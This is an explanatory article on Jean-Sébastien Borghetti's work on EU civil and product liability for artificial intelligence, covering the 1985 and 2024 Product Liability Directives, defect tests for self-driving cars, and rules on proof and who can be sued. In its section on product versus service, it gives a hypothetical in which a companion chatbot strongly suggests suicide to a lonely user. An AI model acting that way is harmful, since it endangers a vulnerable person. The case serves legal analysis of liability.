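# Jean-Sébastien Borghetti on civil and product liability for AI

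## Borghetti and the law of liability he works on

Jean-Sébastien Borghetti (born 1975) is a French professor of private law at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. He works on civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, and especially on product liability, which covers harm from products. Since 2017 he has also written about how these rules should treat artificial intelligence. He took part in two expert projects that preceded the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive.

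Borghetti worked on product liability long before he wrote about AI. His university CV, *Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023), records a doctorate on the subject at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne under Geneviève Viney. The thesis compared several national laws and was published in 2004 as a 756-page book, *La Responsabilité du fait des produits*. He taught at Nantes from 2005 and has held his Paris chair since 2009. The first work on AI in the university's *Liste des publications de Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023) is a 2017 conference paper on accidents caused by autonomous AI. Two articles in English followed in 2019, one on what liability for AI should be based on and one on how an AI system can be defective.

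In 2018 the European Commission set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, and Borghetti was a member until 2020 (his CV gives 2021). The group had two formations. According to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice circulated by the car-parts association CLEPA, the Product Liability Directive Formation was to advise on how the existing EU directive applied to new technologies, and the New Technologies Formation was to develop principles for adapting liability law more broadly. Borghetti's biographies do not name his formation, but he is not among the sixteen members of the New Technologies Formation listed in the annex to the Expert Group's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). By elimination, he sat in the Product Liability Directive Formation. The 2019 report is the work of the New Technologies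 Formation alone, so its recommendations, such as strict liability for people who operate risky AI in public spaces, are not his.

His other institutional role was at the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of European jurists that drafts proposals for legislation. With six colleagues he signed the institute's answer to a Commission consultation, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues' *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. The same seven then wrote a complete replacement for the existing directive, the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022). Borghetti and the Austrian professor Bernhard Koch led the drafting as reporters, and the institute's council approved the text on 5 July 2022. Christiane Wendehorst, who chaired the team, had produced the first full version, and four of the seven had sat in the New Technologies Formation. The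 preface calls the text "very tentative in nature" and mentions considerable time pressure. The ELI Draft is therefore weaker evidence of Borghetti's own views than the articles he wrote alone.

### Fault and defect

In law, the basis of liability is the fact that makes someone liable. The choice of basis matters when, for example, a kettle's lid comes loose as someone pours and boiling water burns her hand.

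Under fault liability, she has to prove that the manufacturer breached a duty to do or not do something, for example by skipping a test of the lid catch or by continuing to sell the kettle after customers complained. She must also prove the burn, and that the breach caused it. The company holds most of the evidence about the breach. If the manufacturer took all the care the law required, she gets nothing from it, however bad the burn.

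Under EU product liability law, she has to prove the burn, a defect in the kettle, and the causal link between the two. She does not have to prove what the manufacturer's engineers knew or neglected. If an examination shows that the lid catch gives way in ordinary use, she has most of the proof she needs. This is strict liability, which does not depend on anyone's fault. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, Borghetti (2023) uses the term in this sense and warns that "fault" is a risky word in European legislation because its meaning differs between legal systems.

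Strict liability is not automatic, though. If she trips while carrying a sound kettle and burns herself, she has no claim, because the kettle was not defective. She bears the burden of proof, which means that she must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and loses if any of the three remains unproven. Borghetti thinks that in many cases liability for a defect is not very different from liability for fault.

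### The 1985 Directive

Until the 1960s, European courts handled harm from products under the ordinary rules of contract and fault. Borghetti gives two main reasons why this changed. The first was the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative (sold in Germany as Contergan) caused severe birth defects. The second was the example of American law, where strict liability for products had become the standard after decisions of the California Supreme Court and the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), an influential statement of American case law. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, published a first draft directive in 1976 and adopted Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) nine years later. Each member state then had to enact it in its own law (transposition).

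The producer is liable, and the term covers the manufacturer of the finished kettle, the maker of a component such as the thermostat, the producer of a raw material, and anyone who presents themselves as the producer by putting their own name or trademark on the product. A supermarket chain that sells kettles under its own brand is therefore a producer. A company that imports the kettle into the EU can be liable too. An ordinary shop is liable only if nobody can identify the producer or importer and the shop does not tell the injured person, within a reasonable time, who made or supplied the kettle.

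Article 6 treats a product as defective if it "does not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect", and a court must weigh every relevant circumstance. The standard is what people may legitimately expect, so neither the victim's private hopes nor the manufacturer's own standards are decisive. Borghetti traces the wording to the "consumer expectations" test in the American Restatement, and notes the irony that by 1985 American lawyers were largely abandoning that test for faulty designs and inadequate instructions.

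Victims can claim only for death, bodily injury and some property damage. Property damage counts if it exceeds €500, the damaged thing is of a type ordinarily meant for private use, and the victim mainly used it that way. If a defective kettle scorches a kitchen worktop, the damage may therefore qualify, but damage to a hotel's reception desk does not. Anyone physically injured can claim, whether or not they were acting as a consumer, so a hotel guest and a receptionist could both claim for a burned hand. For the kettle itself, the buyer has to turn to the seller under the separate rules on sales, as Koch and colleagues point out.

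Once the injured person has proved damage, defect and causation, the producer can still raise a defence. One of these, the development risk defence, nearly caused the project to fail. It frees a producer from liability if the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the kettle's plastic gave off a substance that no scientist yet knew to be harmful, the defence would leave the loss with the victims instead of the producer. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain insisted on the defence, and other governments were also reluctant to give up the fault requirement, for fear of the burden on industry. The compromise kept the defence but let each member state opt out of it, and also let states cap the total sum a producer might owe.

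Two time limits apply. The injured person has three years from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. A ten-year long-stop period also runs from the date the producer put that particular item into circulation. If a kettle went on sale in March 2010 and its lid first failed in June 2021, the claim was already barred, even though the three years had barely begun. The second limit is harshest on people whose illnesses develop slowly, because they may lose the right to claim before they have any symptoms.

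Member states could not make these rules more favourable to victims except where the 1985 Directive gave them an option. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the Directive as full harmonisation, meaning that states could not depart from its rules in either direction. In 2002 it ruled against France and Greece because their implementing laws were too generous to claimants.

### Why AI fits these rules badly

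The kettle might also have a chip, an internet connection and an app that learns when its owner wants tea. The 1985 Directive applies to "movables" and to electricity. Software installed on a physical device causes little difficulty at first sight, because lawyers commonly treat it as a component, so a flaw in the code can make the kettle defective. Koch and colleagues found the position much less certain beyond that point. It was unclear whether the victim could sue the software's developer directly as the maker of a component, what happened if an independent company supplied the software, and whether a separately downloaded app was a product at all. They proposed covering software, including AI systems, arguing that it makes no sense to recognise code as a component and then ignore it when it stands alone.

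The 1985 rules accommodate changes after sale less easily, because they give decisive weight to the moment when the product goes into circulation. A lid catch may wear out, but its design doesn't change, whereas software receives updates over the air and some AI systems keep learning while in use. If the kettle overheats after an update in its third year, the producer can argue that the flaw lies in the update, not in the physical item it sold. Koch and colleagues wanted to spare the victim from having to prove whether the flaw was there from the start or arrived later. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had reached a similar view in 2019, concluding that producers should be liable for defects that appear after sale for as long as they control the updates.

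It can also be hard to explain what went wrong. An engineer can examine a broken catch, but the behaviour of a modern AI model depends on a vast number of numerical settings produced by training, and usually no single one of them is the equivalent of a broken part. A claimant may be able to show that the system did something harmful, but not why it did so or what a safer system would have done. If several connected devices exchange data, she may not even know which of them to blame. For such cases, the Expert Group recommended reversing the burden of proving a defect once the victim has shown that the technology caused the harm, provided that proving the defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly.

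Borghetti and his ELI co-authors accepted that proof was a problem but were wary of special treatment for AI. They asked why the victim of a self-driving car should have an easier path to compensation than the victim of an ordinary one. They accepted that there might be good reasons, but wanted legislators to state them. They also pointed out that product liability does not cover some kinds of harm. A biased recruitment system that screens out qualified applicants causes no physical injury or property damage, so widening the definition of "product" would do little for those applicants.

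### The reform from 2018 to 2026

The Product Liability Directive Formation first met on 8 June 2018. *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, written by a lawyer who attended for the firm Freshfields, reports that participants discussed whether to keep the development risk defence, ease the burden of proof, and extend the ten-year long-stop period to twenty years for products such as medicines. The formation's immediate task was only to help the Commission write guidelines on applying the 1985 Directive to new products, and those guidelines never came out. The Freshfields lawyer observed at the time that guidance could not alter the burden of proof or the long-stop period. Borghetti later wrote, similarly, that guidelines might have stretched the word "product" to cover software but could not have adapted the regime to software's peculiarities or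 added new defendants.

The Commission chose to legislate instead. It opened a public consultation in autumn 2021 and published two proposals on 28 September 2022. The first was for a new directive on defective products to replace the 1985 directive. The second, the proposed AI Liability Directive, was meant to make proof easier in fault-based claims over AI, which fall under national law. Borghetti judged the first proposal technically convincing but found its complexity disconcerting compared with the plain text of the 1985 directive.

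Only the product liability proposal became law, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), which expressly treats software as a product. It entered into force on 8 December 2024. The European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to transpose it. The Commission withdrew the AI proposal in 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers in the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

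The new product rules apply to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on a technology site, that in Germany product liability covers apps, software and AI systems from that date, and that consumers can also claim for lost data. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A kettle that went on sale in November 2026, for example, remains subject to it until the ten-year liability period ends in November 2036, so European courts will be applying both directives for a decade.

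## What liability for AI should be based on

European product liability depends on finding a defect, and it is hard to say what a defect in an AI system would be. Borghetti took up this difficulty in *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (2019), a chapter that grew out of a conference at Münster in April 2018. In a later article, "Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence: What Should its Basis Be?" (June 2019), he argues that the 1985 Directive's notion of defect does not suit AI, because the tests courts use to establish a defect would not work.

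If he is right, liability for AI needs another basis. The main alternatives are fault, strict liability for AI as such, and compensation rules for particular sectors, such as road traffic.

### Fault

Fault is the broadest basis for liability. Wagner (2022) points out in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* that it applies to any human activity, whatever the technology. People who make or use AI systems therefore already owe compensation for harm they negligently cause, without legislators first having to define AI.

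But an accident may happen without anyone having been careless. Unlike the driver of an ordinary car, someone riding in a fully self-driving car doesn't choose its speed or direction. Wagner compares them to a bus passenger, who should not be liable for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer has more influence, and its engineers may have tested too little or ignored reports of near misses. Yet even careful engineers can release a system that later runs someone over, because a machine-learning system learns to drive from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. The victim of that accident would have no fault claim against anyone.

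In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of giving robots legal personality, so that the machine itself could be held liable. Wagner objects that the robot would need money to pay its victims. Manufacturers and operators would have to supply that money, and victims would not be compensated for any harm beyond the amount supplied.

### Testing an algorithm for defect

With the loose kettle lid, a court can compare the broken kettle with others from the same production line. It usually can't do this with a self-driving car that misjudges a cyclist, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and would have made the same mistake. The complaint is about the design, so the court needs another standard. Carnat examines the possible standards in *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 article that draws on Borghetti's chapter and on one by Wagner in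 the same volume.

An invented case helps compare them. A fleet of self-driving cars has 2 serious accidents per 100 million kilometres, compared with 4 for human drivers on the same roads and 1 for the best rival system. One of the fleet's cars hits a cyclist at a junction, and the evidence shows that a careful human driver would have braked in time.

The simplest approach is to treat the collision as a malfunction. Nobody expects a car in normal use to run into a cyclist, so the collision itself would prove the defect and the cyclist would win. Few people would object if a camera had failed before the impact, but here the cameras worked and the software did what its training had led it to do. Carnat warns that if courts count every such crash as a malfunction, manufacturers will pay for virtually all of them, which could hold back a technology that saves lives. The promise of greater safety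 makes this worse by raising people's expectations. Manufacturers can lower those expectations with warnings, such as that a driver must take over in fog. Such a warning may help them against a driver who ignored it, but the cyclist never saw it, and it does not make the car safer.

A breach of a safety standard would give the court a firmer basis for finding a defect. If a technical standard required the car to detect cyclists at a certain distance and the car failed to do so, the cyclist could argue that it was defective without using accident statistics. Carnat favours such standards and doubts that courts should set safety levels for a whole society, since judges may lack the technical knowledge and must focus on the case before them. A standard might, for example, set how much driving a system must complete before it goes on sale.

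Suppose, though, that the fleet met every standard in force. EU safety law presumes that a product that follows the harmonised technical standards meets the essential safety requirements. The cyclist would lose this argument, but the manufacturer could still be liable, because the corresponding defence in the 1985 Directive applies only if complying with mandatory rules caused the defect.

American courts often apply a risk-utility test to designs. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk without unduly impairing the product's usefulness, and if the extra safety is worth more than it costs. Suppose that a serious accident costs €1 million on average, and that matching the best rival's safety would prevent one such accident per 100 million kilometres. The extra safety is then worth one cent per kilometre. The design is defective if the necessary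 sensors and software would add half a cent per kilometre to the fleet's costs, but not if they would add two cents. The result therefore depends on a figure in the manufacturer's accounts, even though the cyclist's injuries are the same in both cases.

A broader version of the test weighs all of a product's risks against all its benefits. The fleet does well on this test because it halves the number of serious accidents. But Carnat, citing Borghetti, objects that weighing them this way assumes the risks and benefits of self-driving are of the same nature and therefore comparable. There is no obvious common unit for measuring a commuter's free hour and a cyclist's broken hip, and the benefit and the harm go to different people.

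Wagner thinks that courts cannot avoid this kind of weighing, because perfect safety is impossible and somebody has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. A survey of people's expectations would not settle the question, since most people expect a product to be safe but have never considered how safe it should be or what more safety would cost. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that the phrase "entitled to expect" will spare a court the calculation, but it is less effective against Borghetti's objection, because two things do not become comparable just because a court has to compare them.

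Carnat, again citing Borghetti, calls the test of what a careful human would have done "fundamentally pointless", although it seems more natural. The fleet is defective on that test, because a human would have braked. One of Carnat's reasons, taken from Wagner, is that self-driving cars cause different accidents from the ones a reasonable human cannot avoid. Suppose that the fleet prevents 3 of the 4 accidents that human drivers would have had, repeats the fourth, and adds the collision with the cyclist, so the total falls from 4 to 2. A court that judges each accident separately will make the manufacturer pay for the new one and give it no credit for the 3 it prevented, while a court that compares totals will find no defect.

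The remaining option is to compare the algorithm with another algorithm. A court could again replay the accident, this time with a different algorithm driving. It would then find a defect whenever some system on the market would have braked, even one with a worse overall record. Carnat, following Borghetti, concludes that courts must compare the two algorithms' overall results rather than their performance in a single situation. Wagner also wants to assess the system as a whole.

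If overall results are compared, the fleet does worse than the best system, with 2 accidents to 1. Carnat also takes from Wagner the objection that, under this test, only the safest algorithm on the market would escape liability, which would be unfair and bad for competition. A manufacturer that had reduced its rate to 1.1 would be in the same position as one still at 2. The 1985 Directive forbids courts to find a product defective merely because a better one came out later, but this rule doesn't cover comparisons with a better product already on sale.

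The cyclist has to prove causation as well as defect, and totals also show little about her own accident. If the fleet would have had all of the best rival's accidents too, the rival would have avoided only half of the fleet's. From the statistics alone, there is then an even chance that the rival would have avoided hers.

In *Product Liability for Defective AI*, Buiten (2023) is more optimistic about basing liability on defect. Buiten wants courts to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and decide how far users must monitor them. The standard would vary with the type of defect and include a risk-utility test based on the AI's design. The invented fleet would pass if the limit were 3 serious accidents per 100 million kilometres and fail if it were 1.5.

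The published version of *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) proposes basing the standard on how much the producer and the user each control the risk and are aware of it. A passenger who cannot steer has little control or awareness, which points towards a demanding standard for the producer. Buiten's approach does not set the rate, but it can make the concept of defect workable once somebody has chosen one. A regulator with data from several fleets seems better placed to make that choice than a judge hearing one cyclist's claim.

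### Strict liability for AI as such

Legislators could also make someone liable because an AI system caused harm, without requiring a defect. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, the volume that contains Borghetti's chapter, give two reasons for adding strict liability for operators or users. First, many of the risks depend on how, and how much, people use a system, and are hard to trace to a defect. Second, whoever keeps a system running creates the added risk and benefits from it, so the system's unpredictability is a poor excuse.

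There is also an economic argument, that the operator can spread the loss in a way the victim cannot. Nobody knows which cyclist the invented fleet will hit, but its operator can expect about 2 serious accidents per 100 million kilometres. At €1 million each, they cost two cents per kilometre, which the operator can insure against or add to the fare.

However, Lohsse and colleagues worry that it would be difficult to describe the special risk precisely enough to avoid imposing strict liability for every use of AI in a smartphone. The European Parliament tried to solve this in 2020 by proposing strict liability only for operators of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that included self-driving cars.

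Wagner opposed that proposal because he thinks strict liability makes sense for people who can prevent harm by taking more care, which users of autonomous systems mostly cannot do. Users can reduce harm by using the system less, but manufacturers can achieve the same effect by charging according to use. He therefore wants to tighten the liability of manufacturers, who design the system and can keep improving it through updates.

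The Parliament's studies take a different approach. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and civil liability*, would place strict liability on the party best able to control and manage a risk, so that victims have a single party to claim against. Bertolini also argues that each technology should have its own rules. A later study from the Parliament's Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, centred on one responsible operator.

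The 2025 study refers to the product liability directive's "failure" to ensure that victims receive compensation, which fits Borghetti's doubts about defect. It disagrees with Wagner on deterrence, emphasizing reputation rather than liability rules. If companies make their products safe mainly to protect their reputation, much of Wagner's case for targeting manufacturers fails, because it rests on prevention. It then matters more that the victim can quickly find one solvent defendant. But the study's solution still requires someone to decide which AI is high-risk, and the cyclist's claim would depend on that classification.

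### Compensation by sector

Legislators can avoid defining AI by basing liability on the activity in which people get hurt. Lohsse and colleagues, who refer to Borghetti's chapter on the choice between general and sector-specific rules, name road traffic and medical products as areas where the law already offers models. They expect sector-specific rules to fit better with the surrounding law but always to lag behind technology. A general rule could cover new risks sooner, but its scope would be less certain.

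French traffic-accident law is one such model. Under the Act of 5 July 1985, known as the *loi Badinter*, a victim has to show that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident and that the accident caused the harm. Liability does not require a fault by the driver or a defect in the car. The driver or keeper (the person who has control of the vehicle) cannot escape liability by blaming an unforeseeable event or a third party.

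Under the Act, an injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger receives compensation for bodily injury unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the harm. A driver's own fault can reduce their compensation or rule it out, so it may matter whether a court regards someone sitting in a self-driving car as its driver or as a passenger. Vehicle insurance is compulsory, so an insurer usually pays.

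Wagner notes that France's and Germany's special strict liability regimes for keepers of motor vehicles apply equally to self-driving cars, and that Germany passed legislation in 2021 to remove any doubt. In France, the invented cyclist would therefore receive compensation whether the fleet's accident rate was 1, 2 or 4, and she would not need to know anything about rival algorithms or the price of better sensors.

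Those questions arise again if the insurer pays her and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer by arguing that the car was defective. The dispute is then between two companies that can afford experts. But if the insurer cannot prove a defect either, it bears the cost and passes it on to the cars' keepers through premiums. The manufacturer then has less financial reason to improve the software, which Wagner wants to avoid. Sector rules of this kind are therefore better at compensating victims than at putting pressure on manufacturers.

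They also help only where a suitable scheme exists. If a household robot knocks someone down the stairs, French traffic law does not apply, and a legislator would have to create a scheme for household robots or rely on general rules.

The EU's new product liability directive still bases liability on defect. Shortly before its adoption, Mayrhofer (2024) observed in *Product liability in the age of AI* that it keeps the old directive's overall concept of liability. Courts must still decide whether an AI system is defective, though they will have a longer list of factors to consider.

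## What the revised Product Liability Directive does for people harmed by AI

The 2024 Directive changes much of what surrounds a court's decision on defect, including how victims can prove their case and whom they can sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), to give the law its full name, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction published in May 2026 brought the start forward by a day.)

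A claim over a medical app shows how the rules work together. A woman photographs a mole, an AI app reports no cause for concern, and months later she learns she has skin cancer.

### Product or service?

Her first step is now easy because the definition of a product includes software. Under the recitals, the law's preamble, it doesn't matter whether the program runs on her phone or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The app can be free, as long as a business supplies it. Free and open-source software that people share outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such code into its product is liable for the code's defects.

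Services remain outside the Directive, and a chatbot on a company's servers could count as either a product or a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two. Borghetti is one of its four "further authors", listed after Koch, Machnikowski and Wendehorst, so the paper is better evidence of what he accepts than of what he would have written himself. Lawsuits in the United States prompted the paper. Claimants there have filed thousands of cases over social media and chatbots, and in one a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms.

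The institute's tentative answer depends on who uses the software. Someone who buys a car uses it, while a taxi passenger buys a service from a company that uses the car. For software, the institute would ask four questions:

1. Who chose this software for the task over other means?
2. Who decides when and how often it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts or other data?
4. Who has the main job of checking the output?

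In one of its illustrations, a lonely person asks a companion chatbot for advice, the chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and the person survives an attempt with severe injuries. The user chooses the chatbot, decides when to open it, types the messages and is the first to judge the replies. The chatbot is therefore a product, and so is the skin app, for the same reasons. If a hospital had run similar software on the woman's scan, the hospital would have been the user and she would have received a service from it, though the developer would still have been liable for a defective product.

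These questions suit tools that act only on command. The answers would be less consistent for an AI agent that runs on its provider's servers and decides when to act. The customer chose the agent, but it is much less clear who determines when it acts or who checks its work.

If a court decides that an offering is a service, the institute sees two other routes to liability. The first is to treat the software behind the service as a product. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that one hospital had made for use in another hospital run by the same municipality. By analogy, a social media company that wrote its own content-moderation system could be liable as the manufacturer of that system. The second route is to treat the service as a component of the app people use to reach it. The institute warns that the Court may find the software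 too closely interwoven with the service for the first argument to work, and may consider the second far-fetched. A claimant in a chatbot case should therefore rely on the argument that the chatbot is a product.

Mere information isn't a product either. In 2021 the Court refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. The institute compares this with a social media user who posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistypes eight minutes as eight hours. Product liability likewise doesn't apply to a platform that only displays the post. But if the platform's AI writes the faulty recipe, or has learned to pick the longest treatment time from many correct recipes, the harm comes from how the software works and the manufacturer can be liable. Since chatbots generate most of what they show, the exception for information should rarely protect their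 makers.

### A defect that appears later

The court must next decide whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect, which is the old test, and as safe as the law requires, which the Directive adds. The European Law Institute reads the test as being about how software behaves. On that reading, a claimant would have to show that the app posed a risk people could reasonably expect it not to pose. She would not have to examine the code or show how the developers could have written it differently.

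A wrong answer is not enough to prove that software is defective, because some errors are unavoidable. National courts will have to decide how often a skin app may be wrong. They may also disagree about whether they can weigh the app's risks against its benefits, which will remain disputed until the Court of Justice rules. The institute cites Borghetti's 2019 chapter on how hard it will be to set the threshold.

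The 2024 Directive settles one point from the debate about self-driving cars. A product is not defective merely because a better one is already on sale or is released later. The manufacturer of the hypothetical fleet is therefore not liable merely because a rival's cars are safer, though a court can still consider the rival's record along with the other circumstances.

Suppose the skin app worked well at first but deteriorated after an update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, which lasts for as long as it can supply updates. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes,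 and an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning is treated as newly released.

In his 2023 article, Borghetti distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, from flaws in the design or the instructions. He argues that how far liability for a defect differs from liability for fault depends on the type of defect. A victim can prove a manufacturing defect without showing that anyone was at fault. To prove a design defect, she normally has to show that somebody should have designed the product differently, which is close to proving fault. An AI app's errors, like the fleet's, will mostly be design defects, so people harmed by AI will mostly have to rely on this less strict form of liability. The institute's reading would help them because it does not require a claimant to show how the design should have been different. On this point,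 the 2026 paper is more favourable to claimants than Borghetti's own article.

Borghetti also regretted that the Commission's proposal, unlike the 2022 ELI Draft, did not mention the safety a product should provide according to its own design. The adopted text lists design among the relevant circumstances but does not include the ELI's comparison of a product with its own design.

### Proving the claim

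The burden of proof remains on the woman. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the app's error rates on different types of skin. The company may have to compile documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from her.

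The court presumes that the app is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It also presumes this if the claimant shows a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. An obvious malfunction would be hard to show for a missed melanoma, since doctors miss them too. It would be easier to show if a companion chatbot encouraged suicide, which it should never do. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.

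The broadest presumption applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect, causation or both, for example because of technical complexity. She then only has to show that the defect or causal link in question is likely. The institute expects this rule to be useful for defective medical AI. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

National law still decides much about causation. Member states differ on what happens when nobody can tell which of two flaws caused the harm, for example whether the app misread a good photograph or the phone's camera was faulty. The Directive also does not settle how courts should treat cases like the chatbot one, where the user's own act comes between the software and the injury, and other influences such as bullying may have contributed.

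Borghetti thought the proposal's rules on disclosure and proof went in the right direction without sacrificing producers' interests. He opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof as too radical for a law that covers every kind of product. His detailed analysis is in "Adapting Product Liability to Digitalization: Trying Not to Put New Wine Into Old Wineskins", a chapter in *Liability for AI* (2023), edited by Lohsse, Schulze and colleagues. The later article refers readers to it for more on proof and the types of damage victims can claim for.

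### Harm that stays uncovered

The Directive covers death and bodily injury, and now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers the loss of private data and drops the €500 threshold for property damage. A freelancer who uses her laptop and files partly for work can claim for damage to the laptop but not for the loss of the files.

Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the Directive. Someone who loses savings because of flawed investment software cannot claim compensation, and neither can a chatbot user whose distress falls short of a medically recognised condition. The European Law Institute points out that harm from discrimination, manipulation or the exploitation of vulnerable people is typical of AI and will often fall outside these rules. Victims may have claims under other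 laws.

Companies cannot claim, and property used only for work remains excluded. Borghetti objects that this makes little sense in a law meant to harmonise the market. He cites the 1999 fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy, which did tens if not hundreds of millions of euros of damage to professional property. If a defective engine caused the fire, as some suspected, the result might have depended on which country's law applied.

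### Finding someone to sue

As before, the victim can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and, for products from outside the EU, the importer. The 2024 Directive adds the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships goods for others. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.

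Distributors are still liable only as a last resort, but they now have a fixed deadline of one month from the victim's request to name one of these companies in the EU, or their own supplier. Online marketplaces are liable on similar terms, but only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied the product.

This list fits physical goods better than apps. Apps need no warehousing or shipping, so there will seldom be a fulfilment provider to sue. An app store can avoid looking like the supplier by clearly naming the developer. If the developer is overseas and has no importer or representative in the EU, the woman may have a good claim but nobody in the EU to bring it against.

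### Why so few people claim

Borghetti considers this a weakness of the whole system and thinks it has little to do with AI. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, he concludes that the 1985 Directive did not achieve its two aims, a common market and consumer protection.

The first aim depends on the idea that different national liability rules would distort competition. Borghetti replies that the applicable law normally depends on where the victim lives, where the product is sold or where the harm occurs. A German and a French manufacturer selling in France therefore face the same rules. He also doubts that liability costs companies enough to influence where they sell. Claims are uncertain and come years later, and the managers who took the decision rarely pay. National laws were also already similar before 1985.

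He argues that "consumer protection" can mean fewer injuries, in the stronger sense, or easier compensation for people who have been injured, in the weaker sense. He has little hope for fewer injuries and sees compensation as the only realistic aim, because the available studies find that product liability has at most a very limited effect on accident rates. The *loi Badinter*, for example, had no apparent effect on French accident figures, whereas speed checks later did.

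Borghetti roughly estimates that very few accidents caused by defective products lead to a compensation claim. A study for the Commission found 547 product liability cases in the courts of the member states between 2000 and 2016, about 32 a year. If these were a third of all claims, as the study's respondents suggested, there were about 1,700 claims in total, or 100 a year. Borghetti assumes that defective products cause a million accidents a year, which gives roughly one claim for every 10,000 accidents. He admits that the assumption has no scientific basis, and the study clearly missed many cases. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, only about 1% of accidents would lead to a claim.

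His French comparison is more convincing because it relies less on that study. He estimates from appeal court records that there are about 600 claims a year, against possibly more than 100,000 product accidents. That would mean less than about 0.6% of accidents lead to a claim, compared with nearly 10% for road accidents. The number of product accidents is still a guess, but even a large error would not close the gap.

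Cross-border claims are very rare. In the same 17 years, the study found 21 cases against a defendant from another member state and four against one from outside the EU. Victims can usually sue in the country where the harm occurred, so the need to travel to a foreign court does not fully explain the low numbers. Borghetti concludes that a producer selling directly into another country is in practice immune. The figures exclude settlements, but he would be surprised if cross-border settlements were common.

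### What he asked for and what the EU adopted

Borghetti considered repealing the Directive but thought this politically impossible. He warned that extending an ineffective law to software would achieve little, and asked for changes that would help people harmed by any product.

| Borghetti's demand in 2023 | Text adopted in 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers liable as a matter of principle | Liable only as a last resort | No |
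| Online platforms liable as a matter of principle | Liable as a last resort, if they appear to be the supplier; also liable when they act as fulfilment providers for goods from outside the EU and there is no importer or representative | In part |
| No development risk defence | Defence kept, but states may make exceptions for specific types of product | In small part |
| No long-stop period for bodily injury | Ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear | In part |
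| Cover for professional property | Property used only for work excluded | No |

Borghetti wanted victims to be able to sue the shop because they know where it is. Denmark and France allowed such claims until the 1985 Directive forced them to stop. The usual objection is that shops cannot inspect what they sell. Borghetti answers that importers can't either, and they are already liable. The Court of Justice also objected that the shop would then sue the producer, making two lawsuits instead of one. He replies that when the producer is foreign, the realistic alternative is no lawsuit.

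He makes a similar case for holding platforms liable, because customers can easily contact them and they can ban dangerous goods. In a 2020 test by the consumer organisation BEUC, 66% of 250 products bought from online marketplaces failed EU safety rules. Some critics fear that small platforms could not bear the cost. Borghetti thinks platforms that sell too many defective products would be worst affected, but one serious injury could also ruin a small, uninsured platform with a good record.

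Borghetti says that liability hardly changes how companies behave, yet he expects it to make shops and platforms choose safer products. These claims are in some tension, so his case for suing shops and platforms is strongest if it rests on compensation alone.

The development risk defence matters most for AI. Borghetti found only one judgment in which France's highest civil court let a producer avoid liability by using it, but defendants often raise it, which prolongs disputes and discourages victims. Its supporters say that companies cannot insure against unknown risks and would develop fewer new products without the defence. He answers that insurers never foresee a particular design defect, and that he has seen little evidence of companies giving up products for this reason. He argues that the manufacturer of a product that is unpredictable by nature should bear that risk.

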